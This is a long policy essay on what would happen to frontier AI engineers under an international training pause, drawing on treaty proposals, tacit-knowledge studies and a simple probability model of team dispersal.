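# Where Frontier AI Engineers Would Go During an International Training Pause

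## What a training pause would stop and whom it would idle

A training pause is an agreement between states to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set size or capability, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. No states have made one. Several groups have drafted proposals, mostly because they fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it.

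A pause would also end the daily work of the people who train the models, but they would keep their skills. An idled engineer is someone whose main work was frontier training or research and who is no longer allowed to do it, whether or not a company still pays their salary. Idled engineers might stay where they are, move to another industry or a startup, join a defense agency, or emigrate to a non-participating state, one that has not joined the agreement. A few might enter a covert program, a secret project that a state runs or protects to do what the agreement forbids.

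### The work of a frontier training run

A frontier training run trains a model at or near the most capable level of its day, using many thousands of accelerators. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI. The model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The software gives the network a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. In a large run, the chips do this in sync for weeks or months.

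Building a frontier model takes several kinds of specialist. Data engineers collect and filter text and code, remove duplicates, and prepare the tasks the model will practice on later. Pre-training researchers choose the network's size, layout and mix of training data. Testing these choices at full size is usually too expensive, so they train a series of small models and extrapolate. Distributed-systems engineers write the software that splits one model across thousands of chips and keeps the chips from waiting on each other. Cluster operators maintain the machines. At this scale some hardware is always failing, and one fault can stall the whole run until someone restarts it from a saved copy. After pre-training, reinforcement learning teams have the model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behavior scores well. Evaluation staff test what the model can do and whether the company can safely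 release it.

A pause would hit these jobs very unevenly, and how unevenly depends on the text of the agreement.

### The MIRI draft: a low ceiling and a ban on research

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would try to bring in nearly every other state.

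The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is a rough gauge of its size. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval and works under monitoring. Below 10^22, anyone may train without approval. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and they class both as near-frontier for 2025. The ban would therefore reach the companies just behind the leaders as well as the leaders themselves. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study.

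A second limit bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator commonly used as a unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If an H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of that in practice, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. An engineer with a private cluster of legal size could therefore train little beyond small models.

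Limits on training do not stop progress, though, because researchers keep getting more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on computation alone would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would continue to advance it.

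For that reason the draft also covers controlled research, which stays legal under monitoring, and banned research, which is illegal for everyone. The 2025 draft calls both "restricted", but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word only for banned research. That usage is more useful, so restricted research here means research that the agreement bans because it would advance frontier AI or weaken verification. It includes work on general-purpose capabilities and probably methods for training one model across many scattered sites, because inspectors would struggle to find such a run. It might also include work on better AI chips. Scher leaves the exact boundary open, which makes it hard to work out who would lose a job.

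The research ban matters a great deal for the people involved because developing ideas takes far less hardware than training finished models. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them on less than eight H100-equivalents, an amount Scher considers practically undetectable. But many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, and an engineer cut off from big clusters can't tell which will fail. An idled pre-training researcher could still invent at home, illegally, but would be increasingly unsure whether the inventions worked.

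Permitted work, meaning AI work that the agreement still allows, would include:

- running existing models and selling access to them
- training below 10^22 FLOP, and training up to 10^24 with approval and only by approved methods
- building models for one application, such as self-driving cars
- controlled research, under monitoring

Research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, would presumably also continue, since Scher and colleagues suggest a mature alignment field as one condition for lifting the ban. They expect the field to take a long time to mature, potentially decades, and doubt that five years would be enough. A halt that long would require most idled engineers to change careers.

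### Plan A: a short stop, then a restart in public

The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2040: Plan A" on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario, not a treaty text. Its authors recommend it but do not expect it to happen. Five of them put the odds at between 3 and 15 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026).

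In the scenario, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centers declare their chips, each side inspects the other's sites, and all new training runs stop. Companies may keep running existing models for customers while the two governments install devices in each other's data centers to check that nobody is training. By the end of that year, most of the world has joined a body called the Consortium. Training restarts in 2030. In 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops capability growth again, and scaling resumes in 2040.

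The first stop would therefore idle an engineer for about a year, perhaps less. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, expects existing employers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to resume training afterward, in licensed data centers and under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

But the jobs would not all come back in their old form. After 2030 companies would have to publish almost all their research, though customers' use of the models would stay private. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that software progress pauses from about 2030 while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033. Companies may still look for new algorithms, but the Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A restart on those terms would need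 many people who can run very large clusters and fewer who invent training methods. The secrets that make a researcher valuable to a rival or foreign company would lose much of their value once companies had to publish.

Human know-how is much less of a concern in the 2035 stop. By then, according to Hamamoto, AIs and robots in the scenario do about 85 percent of all labor by economic value. If that is even roughly right, where people go matters mainly in the 2029 stop.

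The AI Futures Project also sketches Plan S, an indefinite halt that resembles the MIRI draft. Under Plan S, the major nations ban AI research outright, and computer scientists come to shun it as biologists shun human cloning. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* makes the good objection that the line between legitimate and taboo research would be much less clear than in cloning, and that enforcing it would require intrusive surveillance. Because the line would be unclear, honest engineers would also have to guess whether a new job was legal.

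### Which jobs would survive

Neither proposal describes its effects on each role in a training team, so the effects below are inferred from their rules. Pre-training researchers would lose the most. The MIRI draft would make their specialty largely illegal, and even Plan A would leave them with nothing to launch for a year. Reinforcement learning teams would be in nearly the same position, except where they could use approved methods to adapt small models to a narrow use.

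Distributed-systems engineers could find other work more easily, because serving a large model to millions of users also means splitting it across many chips. Cluster operators would mostly keep their jobs, since both proposals leave the data centers running. Data engineers fall somewhere in between, because they could still work on narrow models. Demand for evaluation staff might even rise, since Scher lists tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities among the ways to catch cheating.

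So a company could lose its whole training program and still have work for much of its technical staff. That work might not keep the people a restart would need most, because the researchers with the least permitted work also have the rarest skills.

### How many people

Scher gives a range from thousands to tens of millions of people and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The low end counts the technical staff of frontier AI companies. The high end counts all software engineers plus the employees of AI chip companies, so it includes many people who might conceivably contribute but don't now.

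Scher's figures estimate how many people have skills relevant enough to warrant attention from inspectors. The draft's plan to verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers depends on that number being small. A pause would probably idle fewer people than his central estimate, since some frontier staff build products or serve models and would carry on. The number could be higher if the agreement also banned research on AI chips. A few thousand to a few tens of thousands seems a fair guess, though the scope of the ban is very uncertain.

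Scher also estimates informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level once the law forbids it, though he calls the figure speculative. For 20,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 still at work, some of them presumably in covert programs or non-participating states.

All of this assumes that people still do most of the research when the pause begins. Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of it by then, possibly all. In that case, the number of human researchers would matter less and control over copies of the models would matter more.

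### Where the politics stands

As of early October 2026, no government has agreed to a training pause. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Beijing's statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). Neither side committed to slowing development. Four days after the announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

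Such talks could still lay groundwork. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The AI Futures Project has also kept arguing its case. It published a one-page policy summary in September, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Hamamoto reports.

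Companies are a further obstacle. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a prediction of strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which employ the engineers a pause would idle. Some companies have halted runs voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September according to the Associated Press, but a voluntary halt does not bind competitors.

### Two quantities to follow

Wherever idled engineers go, their choices change two things.

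One is the know-how left at home for a later restart. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and from each other and which written instructions do not fully convey. A group that stops practicing may suffer know-how decay, the loss of its abilities over time. The group would go without practice for a year under Plan A and perhaps for decades under the MIRI draft. The loss could matter at short notice under Finke's proposal for ending an agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising the limits, but he would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' warning. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date and does not allow for the time needed to find and rehire the people who would run it.

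Keeping know-how at home also has a drawback, because it shortens breakout time, the time a party would need to gain a dangerous or decisive capability after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in place makes breakout faster than it would be if states dismantled them, in which case rebuilding might take a decade or more. Keeping the teams together as well would make breakout faster still.

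The other quantity is the know-how that reaches others. The concern here is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups without it. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. Engineers who emigrate could shorten that time. A block move, in which several members of one team go together to the same new employer, might shorten it more than if the same people scattered.

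## How training know-how is held in teams and lost when they split

Block moves could matter so much because part of a team's skill exists only while its members work together. A training team keeps some of what it knows in papers, code and the logs of earlier runs, which anyone with access can copy and which the company still has after an employee leaves. Other know-how is in one person's head. A pre-training researcher may sense from a run's error curve that something is wrong long before the model fails, without being able to say what gave it away. And some know-how depends on several people at once. When a run stalls, fixing it may take one engineer who recognizes a network fault, another who remembers a similar fault from last year, and a third who wrote the software that has to change.

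How much training know-how is in documents and how much is in teams matters for a pause. If documents held nearly all of it, a company could let its engineers go and later restart from its archives, and a thief could start training from a stolen copy. Both would be much harder if teams held most of it. Nobody seems to have measured this inside a frontier AI company, so the best evidence comes from laser physics, nuclear weapons, banking and manufacturing.

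### Copying a laser from its description

A small, cheap laser is a good test of how much know-how documents can convey. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory ran the first one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins, a sociologist, asked at each laboratory who else was working on the device, and by the summer of 1971 he had found seven laboratories in Britain. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique.

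Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and written sources were plentiful. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of know-how between laboratories, and in four of them a person moved for a long period.

Rivalry explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer what they hadn't asked about. But much of the detail was missing because the builders themselves didn't know it was important. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very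 precise. A British team tried to meet that standard and found it impossible. Another British team filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American team used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins described an even smaller detail in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stands on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long for the current to rise fast enough, and the laser fails. Builders who had seen a working laser made a metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode.

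Seven laboratories are a small sample, and all of them could ask for help by telephone, so none had much reason to persist with documents alone. Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without any help. One British and one French group were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced design. Better documents also helped somewhat. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory trying to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

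Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. He attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Software is easier to copy than a laser. Training code specifies every operation, so a thief with the same chips could run it again, whereas a circuit diagram leaves out the length of a wire. The laser study therefore probably overstates how much know-how someone with a complete codebase would lack. It is a better guide to what happens when someone runs the code on a different cluster or uses it to train a larger model, because settings that worked for reasons nobody recorded may then stop working.

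### Building the same bomb twice

Nuclear weapons design is closer to frontier training in scale and in cost per attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, a state that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent much of it. The fuller account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories and on the histories of the states that built bombs after the United States.

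The Manhattan Project shows how badly experts can overestimate what written knowledge lets them do. By early 1943 physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems the physicists had not foreseen, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

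Decades later, nuclear weapons designers still described their work as partly an art. They relied on computer simulations but knew these were approximate, so they checked them against a limited number of very expensive full tests. They prized judgment about when to trust the computer. They said a new designer, even one with a background in the right physics, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put what designers knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject changed too fast. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

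The designers' judgment was partly collective. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues who had been through tests, and no design went into production without extensive review. Pre-training researchers are in a similar position because they extrapolate from small runs. The comparison is weaker for people who write data pipelines or serving software, because they can test their work every day.

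Two countries' attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb come close to an experiment. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but no one who had worked at Los Alamos. Its scientists took four years, slightly longer than the original project. An official questioned the Soviet design team leader's request for 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number.

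Britain had experienced people as well as information when it set out to build an atomic bomb. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where they made up under 1 percent of the technical staff and were spread widely across its divisions. Afterward they helped compile a working manual from memory. The British bomb still took five years. The veterans could list the components and state the principle, but they lacked know-how in the trades none of them had practiced. None knew, for example, how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Early plans had assumed a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself.

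MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that this evidence is limited. Both countries had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Britain was also short of resources, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Many of the American designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress that their judgment was irreplaceable, but the minority who favored a ban agreed that it was.

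However, three of the four countries that moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States did so faster than the Americans had, and MacKenzie concludes that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step, building an atomic bomb. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a government can then be confident that its money won't be wasted. A state whose companies already train mid-sized models probably resembles a country with an atomic bomb more than one starting from nothing, so it might need very few recruits.

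### What people lose by moving

The clearest numbers on what happens when top performers change employers come from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. On average, when a bank hired a star, the star's performance dropped sharply, the group around the star worked less well, and the bank's market value fell. CBS News reported in a summary of the research that 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year they switched, so more than half did not.

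A related study of analysts in the same industry, *Can They Take It With Them?*, separates the movers by where they went and with whom:

| How the analyst moved | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| Alone | Among the steepest falls; the overall decline lasted at least five years |
| To a firm with lesser capabilities | Among the steepest falls; the overall decline lasted at least five years |
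| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | A fall that lasted two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

If engineers behave like analysts, their value after a move depends as much on the destination as on the person. A lone engineer who joins a weak laboratory abroad would lose much of that value, at least for some years. A group that moves together might lose very little, and so might an individual who joins a strong laboratory. A restart at home would also suffer, because a company that lets a team scatter and then hires replacements one at a time would be hiring in the most wasteful way.

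The analysts chose to move, however, which weakens the inference. A bank may poach a whole team because the team is unusually strong, and an analyst may leave alone after a falling-out. Their work also differs from engineering. Harvard Business Review's *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004) reports that the same researchers saw top scientists and software developers fade after changing companies too, but the detailed data cover only analysts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, which draws on research about American football, concludes that the nature of the job sometimes determines whether a performer can repeat past results elsewhere. An idled engineer who designs filters for training data could probably work much as before at a new company, but one who spent five years on a single company's cluster software would have more to relearn.

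Deaths help isolate the effect of losing a teammate, because they do not usually depend on how well a team is working. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors after a co-inventor died prematurely. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was about 15 percent lower. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, and the value of a partnership grew with the time the partners had spent together.

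A 15 percent loss is substantial, though the survivor kept most of their output. An inventor who loses one collaborator still has the others, so an engineer who loses a whole team would probably lose at least that much. The loss affects people who stay as well as those who leave. A researcher who remains on the payroll through a pause, but loses the colleagues they relied on, would contribute less to a restart than you would expect from their résumé.

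### What a team forgets while it stands still

Even a team that stays together would lose know-how. Economists call this organizational forgetting, and most of their measurements of it come from factories, where they can count labor hours per unit.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Workers normally need fewer hours per aircraft as a factory gains experience, but when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours went back up. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year unless new production replaced it.

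Losing 39 percent of experience reduces ability by less than 39 percent, because workers learn far more from the first aircraft they build than from later ones. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labor needed by 20 percent, a common rule of thumb for aircraft. A factory that reopened after one idle year would then need about 17 percent more labor per unit than before it closed, and after five idle years it would need about 2.2 times as much. On these assumptions, a stop as short as the first one in Plan A would be a minor setback, but a stop of the length that Scher and colleagues expect would undo much of the learning.

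Estimates of how quickly organizations forget differ a good deal. Earlier research on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War implied that a yard would lose nearly everything it had learned within a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the records and estimated a much lower rate. The estimates seem to depend heavily on the data and on what else the researcher allows for, such as changes in the product or the workforce. Factory work is also more repetitive than frontier training. A training team's older lessons go out of date even while it keeps working, so some of what it forgot during a pause would have had little value anyway.

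Weapons laboratories offer a closer analogy, because they also lost access to full-scale tests while keeping their staff. During a voluntary three-year halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, American designers relied more on their simulations and came to trust them more, especially as some senior people left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated how aging affected their weapons. A training team that ran only small experiments during a pause could likewise come to trust them too much.

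The longer halt in nuclear testing since the 1990s has gone better than many designers feared. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how American laboratories got some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and kept permission for underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They used these to recruit and train new weapons scientists. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately rests on expert judgment. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes how designers worried that even a new epoxy in an aging weapon might stop it from working.

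So a state that wants to preserve know-how can keep much of it, at great expense, through practice on something close to the real task. The equivalent for AI would be an engineering team that keeps running large clusters for permitted work. This would preserve more of the skills of distributed-systems engineers than of pre-training researchers.

### A model of who ends up together

A simple calculation helps to show what scattering does. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published study.

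Take a team with k specialties and m people in each. Each person independently ends up in a given place with probability q. The place might be the old company or a particular foreign state. One person is absent with probability 1 − q, so all m people in a specialty are absent with probability (1 − q)^m. The place therefore has at least one person from that specialty with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For it to have all k specialties, this must happen k times over:

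chance of full coverage = (1 − (1 − q)^m)^k

With ten specialties and five people in each, the team has 50 members, and the results are:

| Chance that each person ends up there (q) | People expected, of 50 | Specialties expected, of 10 | Chance that all ten are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.0 | about 1 in 15 billion |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.1 | about 1 in 7,500 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 8.3 | 0.16 |
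| 0.5 | 25 | 9.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 10.0 | 0.98 |

A company that kept 70 percent of the team would almost certainly still have every specialty. Its odds would be decent if it kept half and poor if it kept 30 percent. A foreign state that attracted 2 percent of the team would get one person on average and have essentially no chance of covering every specialty. If each specialty had two people instead of five, a company that kept 70 percent of the team would have every specialty only 39 percent of the time.

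The tiny figure for 2 percent applies to one team, not the whole industry. Suppose a pause idles 2,000 people, 200 in each of ten specialties, and 2 percent of them go to the same country. That country gets about 40 people and has a 0.84 probability of covering all ten specialties. The recruits would come from different companies and know different codebases, so they would be solo movers, the kind of hire that did worst on Wall Street. As a group, they would still be far more dangerous than one person from one team.

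The formula also leaves out several things that push the answer up or down, sometimes by enormous factors.

Group moves matter most, because they break the assumption that people decide independently. If ten colleagues, one from each specialty, agree to go abroad together and there is a 2 percent chance that they do, the chance that every specialty is covered abroad is at least 2 percent, about 300 million times what the formula gives. Deciding as a group lowers coverage at home. If all 50 people stay or leave together, with a 70 percent chance of staying, the company has a 70 percent chance of keeping every specialty, instead of the 98 percent it would have if they decided independently.

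Generalists make full coverage more likely everywhere, especially where few people go. Suppose the ten specialties form five pairs, and each of the 50 people knows both halves of one pair. The chance of full coverage at q = 0.02 then rises from 1 in 15 billion to about 1 in 5,000. Small companies tend to produce generalists because their staff have to cover several specialties. Someone who knows a little about everything may not be good enough at any of it to run a frontier cluster, so the true gain is probably smaller.

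A company that keeps its code and logs can do without some specialists for a while, since a competent newcomer can learn a good deal from working software. The formula therefore understates real prospects at home. It overstates the prospects of a foreign laboratory that hires people without their code, because the laboratory must rebuild that code even if it has all ten specialties. Theft of the code would remove most of the difference between the two. One person with the right documents can help a program a great deal, as A.Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

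Accelerators matter only as a constraint on places that lack them. Ten specialists with a few dozen chips can't practice frontier training, even if their team is complete. A state with a large cluster doesn't face this constraint, and people become the scarcer input there.

The formula also assumes one person per specialty is enough and ignores whether the people have worked together. Both assumptions make its estimates too optimistic, at home and abroad. A frontier run needs several people in most roles, if only to cover nights and illness, and the inventors' patents suggest that partnerships take years to reach their full value.

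Learning at the new laboratory would offset some of the loss, and its effect would grow with time. A laboratory with seven of ten specialties can train its own people in the other three. British laser builders learned what they needed through a few visits and telephone calls once someone who knew the answer was willing to talk, while a nuclear weapons designer needed five years. Learning frontier training probably takes a length of time between the two, closer to the lasers for data work and closer to the weapons for large-scale pre-training. AI agents that could fill in for a missing specialist would shorten the wait. Meanwhile, the team at home would be forgetting some of its skills, so a destination that looked hopeless in the first month of a pause might look quite capable after three years.

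## What decides whether an idled engineer stays, changes jobs or emigrates

The calculation above used invented odds of a person ending up in each place, but in a real pause those odds would depend on thousands of private decisions. Many idled engineers wouldn't have to decide right away, because their companies could keep paying them after their work stopped. The MIRI draft and Plan A both let companies go on selling access to models they have already trained, and in 2026 that business became large enough to pay a lot of staff.

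### The revenue behind the payroll

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, and an unnamed source put OpenAI's at $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two quarterly figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

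Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates diverged in the autumn. Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $81 billion in November, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of that month, unchanged from the end of September. The OpenAI figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reposted in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which is openly hostile to the company.

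Salaries are small next to these sums. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. At $1 million each per year in cash, which is probably too high, its payroll would be $5.3 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which alone would cover that payroll for more than 20 years.

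The main threat to these jobs is the companies' computing contracts. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and it owes the money however business goes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A broader total in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* is $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That is roughly $100 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue run rate, so its plans depend on growth that a pause might end. OpenAI looks weaker still, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Laying off researchers would save too little to fix a problem of this size at either company, but a company in distress might lay them off anyway.

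Old models might also stop selling. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. How badly this would hurt a company that can't release new models depends on why customers switch.

Customers switch models when a better one comes out, and during a pause no rival inside the agreement would have one. Developers outside it could keep improving their models, though. If Scher and colleagues are right that the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, the old models might keep their customers for about that long.

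### Salary and shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them in stages over several years. Employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested shares, so they have a reason to stay as long as the shares are worth something.

Anthropic's staff options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $50.1 billion of that had vested, leaving some $48 billion that staff would receive only if they stayed.

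A pause would probably cut the share price sharply. The $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought for its November listing was about 17 times its run rate, so investors were paying mostly for growth. But people with old options could still make a large profit. The average exercise price is $2.89, and Mint gives an assumed listing price of $74. If the shares fell by 80 percent, to $14.80, the profit on each option would fall from about $71 to about $12. An engineer with 100,000 unvested options would still gain about $1.2 million by staying until they vested. A recent hire, paid in shares at close to today's price, would have much less reason to wait.

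Vested shares, by contrast, make it easier to leave, because an engineer who has sold them can afford to quit. Eligible Anthropic staff could transfer up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results, IBTimes UK reports. Palazzolo raised the question of mass departures on the day trading began, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Some newly rich staff might retire if a pause took away the interesting work, and the company would lose their know-how without anyone else gaining it. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so a pause before then could leave its staff with shares they can't easily sell.

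Companies can prepare employees for the loss of their equity's value. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The forum post *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* proposes telling every new hire that the default plan is to pause someday and that their equity might then plummet in value. Either practice would tend to select people who would tolerate a pause, though applicants who want the job have an obvious reason to give the answer the company wants.

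### The frontier and its machines

Some people would accept lower pay to keep training the best models, partly for the status. Capabilities researchers would have the least to do in a pause, and *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written after OpenAI's staff revolted over the firing of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, describes them as often the highest-status people in their companies.

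Scientists do sometimes give up work they enjoy. Synthetic biologists recently agreed to halt research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes a similar step in AI, was inspired by them. But few livelihoods depended on mirror life. A commenter on the older post cites a counterexample, the tens of thousands of people who worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite knowing the danger.

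Anyone determined to continue would need accelerators. The same commenter thinks experienced staff are scarce because fewer than a few thousand people have ever had access to large clusters. Under the MIRI draft, an engineer who quit to work alone would lose the means to practice. A large company that still ran clusters for customers would be more attractive, particularly to distributed-systems engineers, as would a state outside the agreement with its own large cluster.

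Engineers who left would also lose their AI assistants, at least for a while. In August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research groups worked about 19 hours for every hour their human colleagues worked, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarizes the company's own study. A foreign program could replace the assistants by buying access to the same models, unless the seller or the pause agreement prevented it.

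### Opinions about the risk

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the speed of AI development. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not call for the slowdown itself, although Gold (2026) presented the letter that way in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter, stresses this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

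The signatories also disagree about whether going slower would help. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that it would buy much-needed time and that no one is willing to stop alone. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

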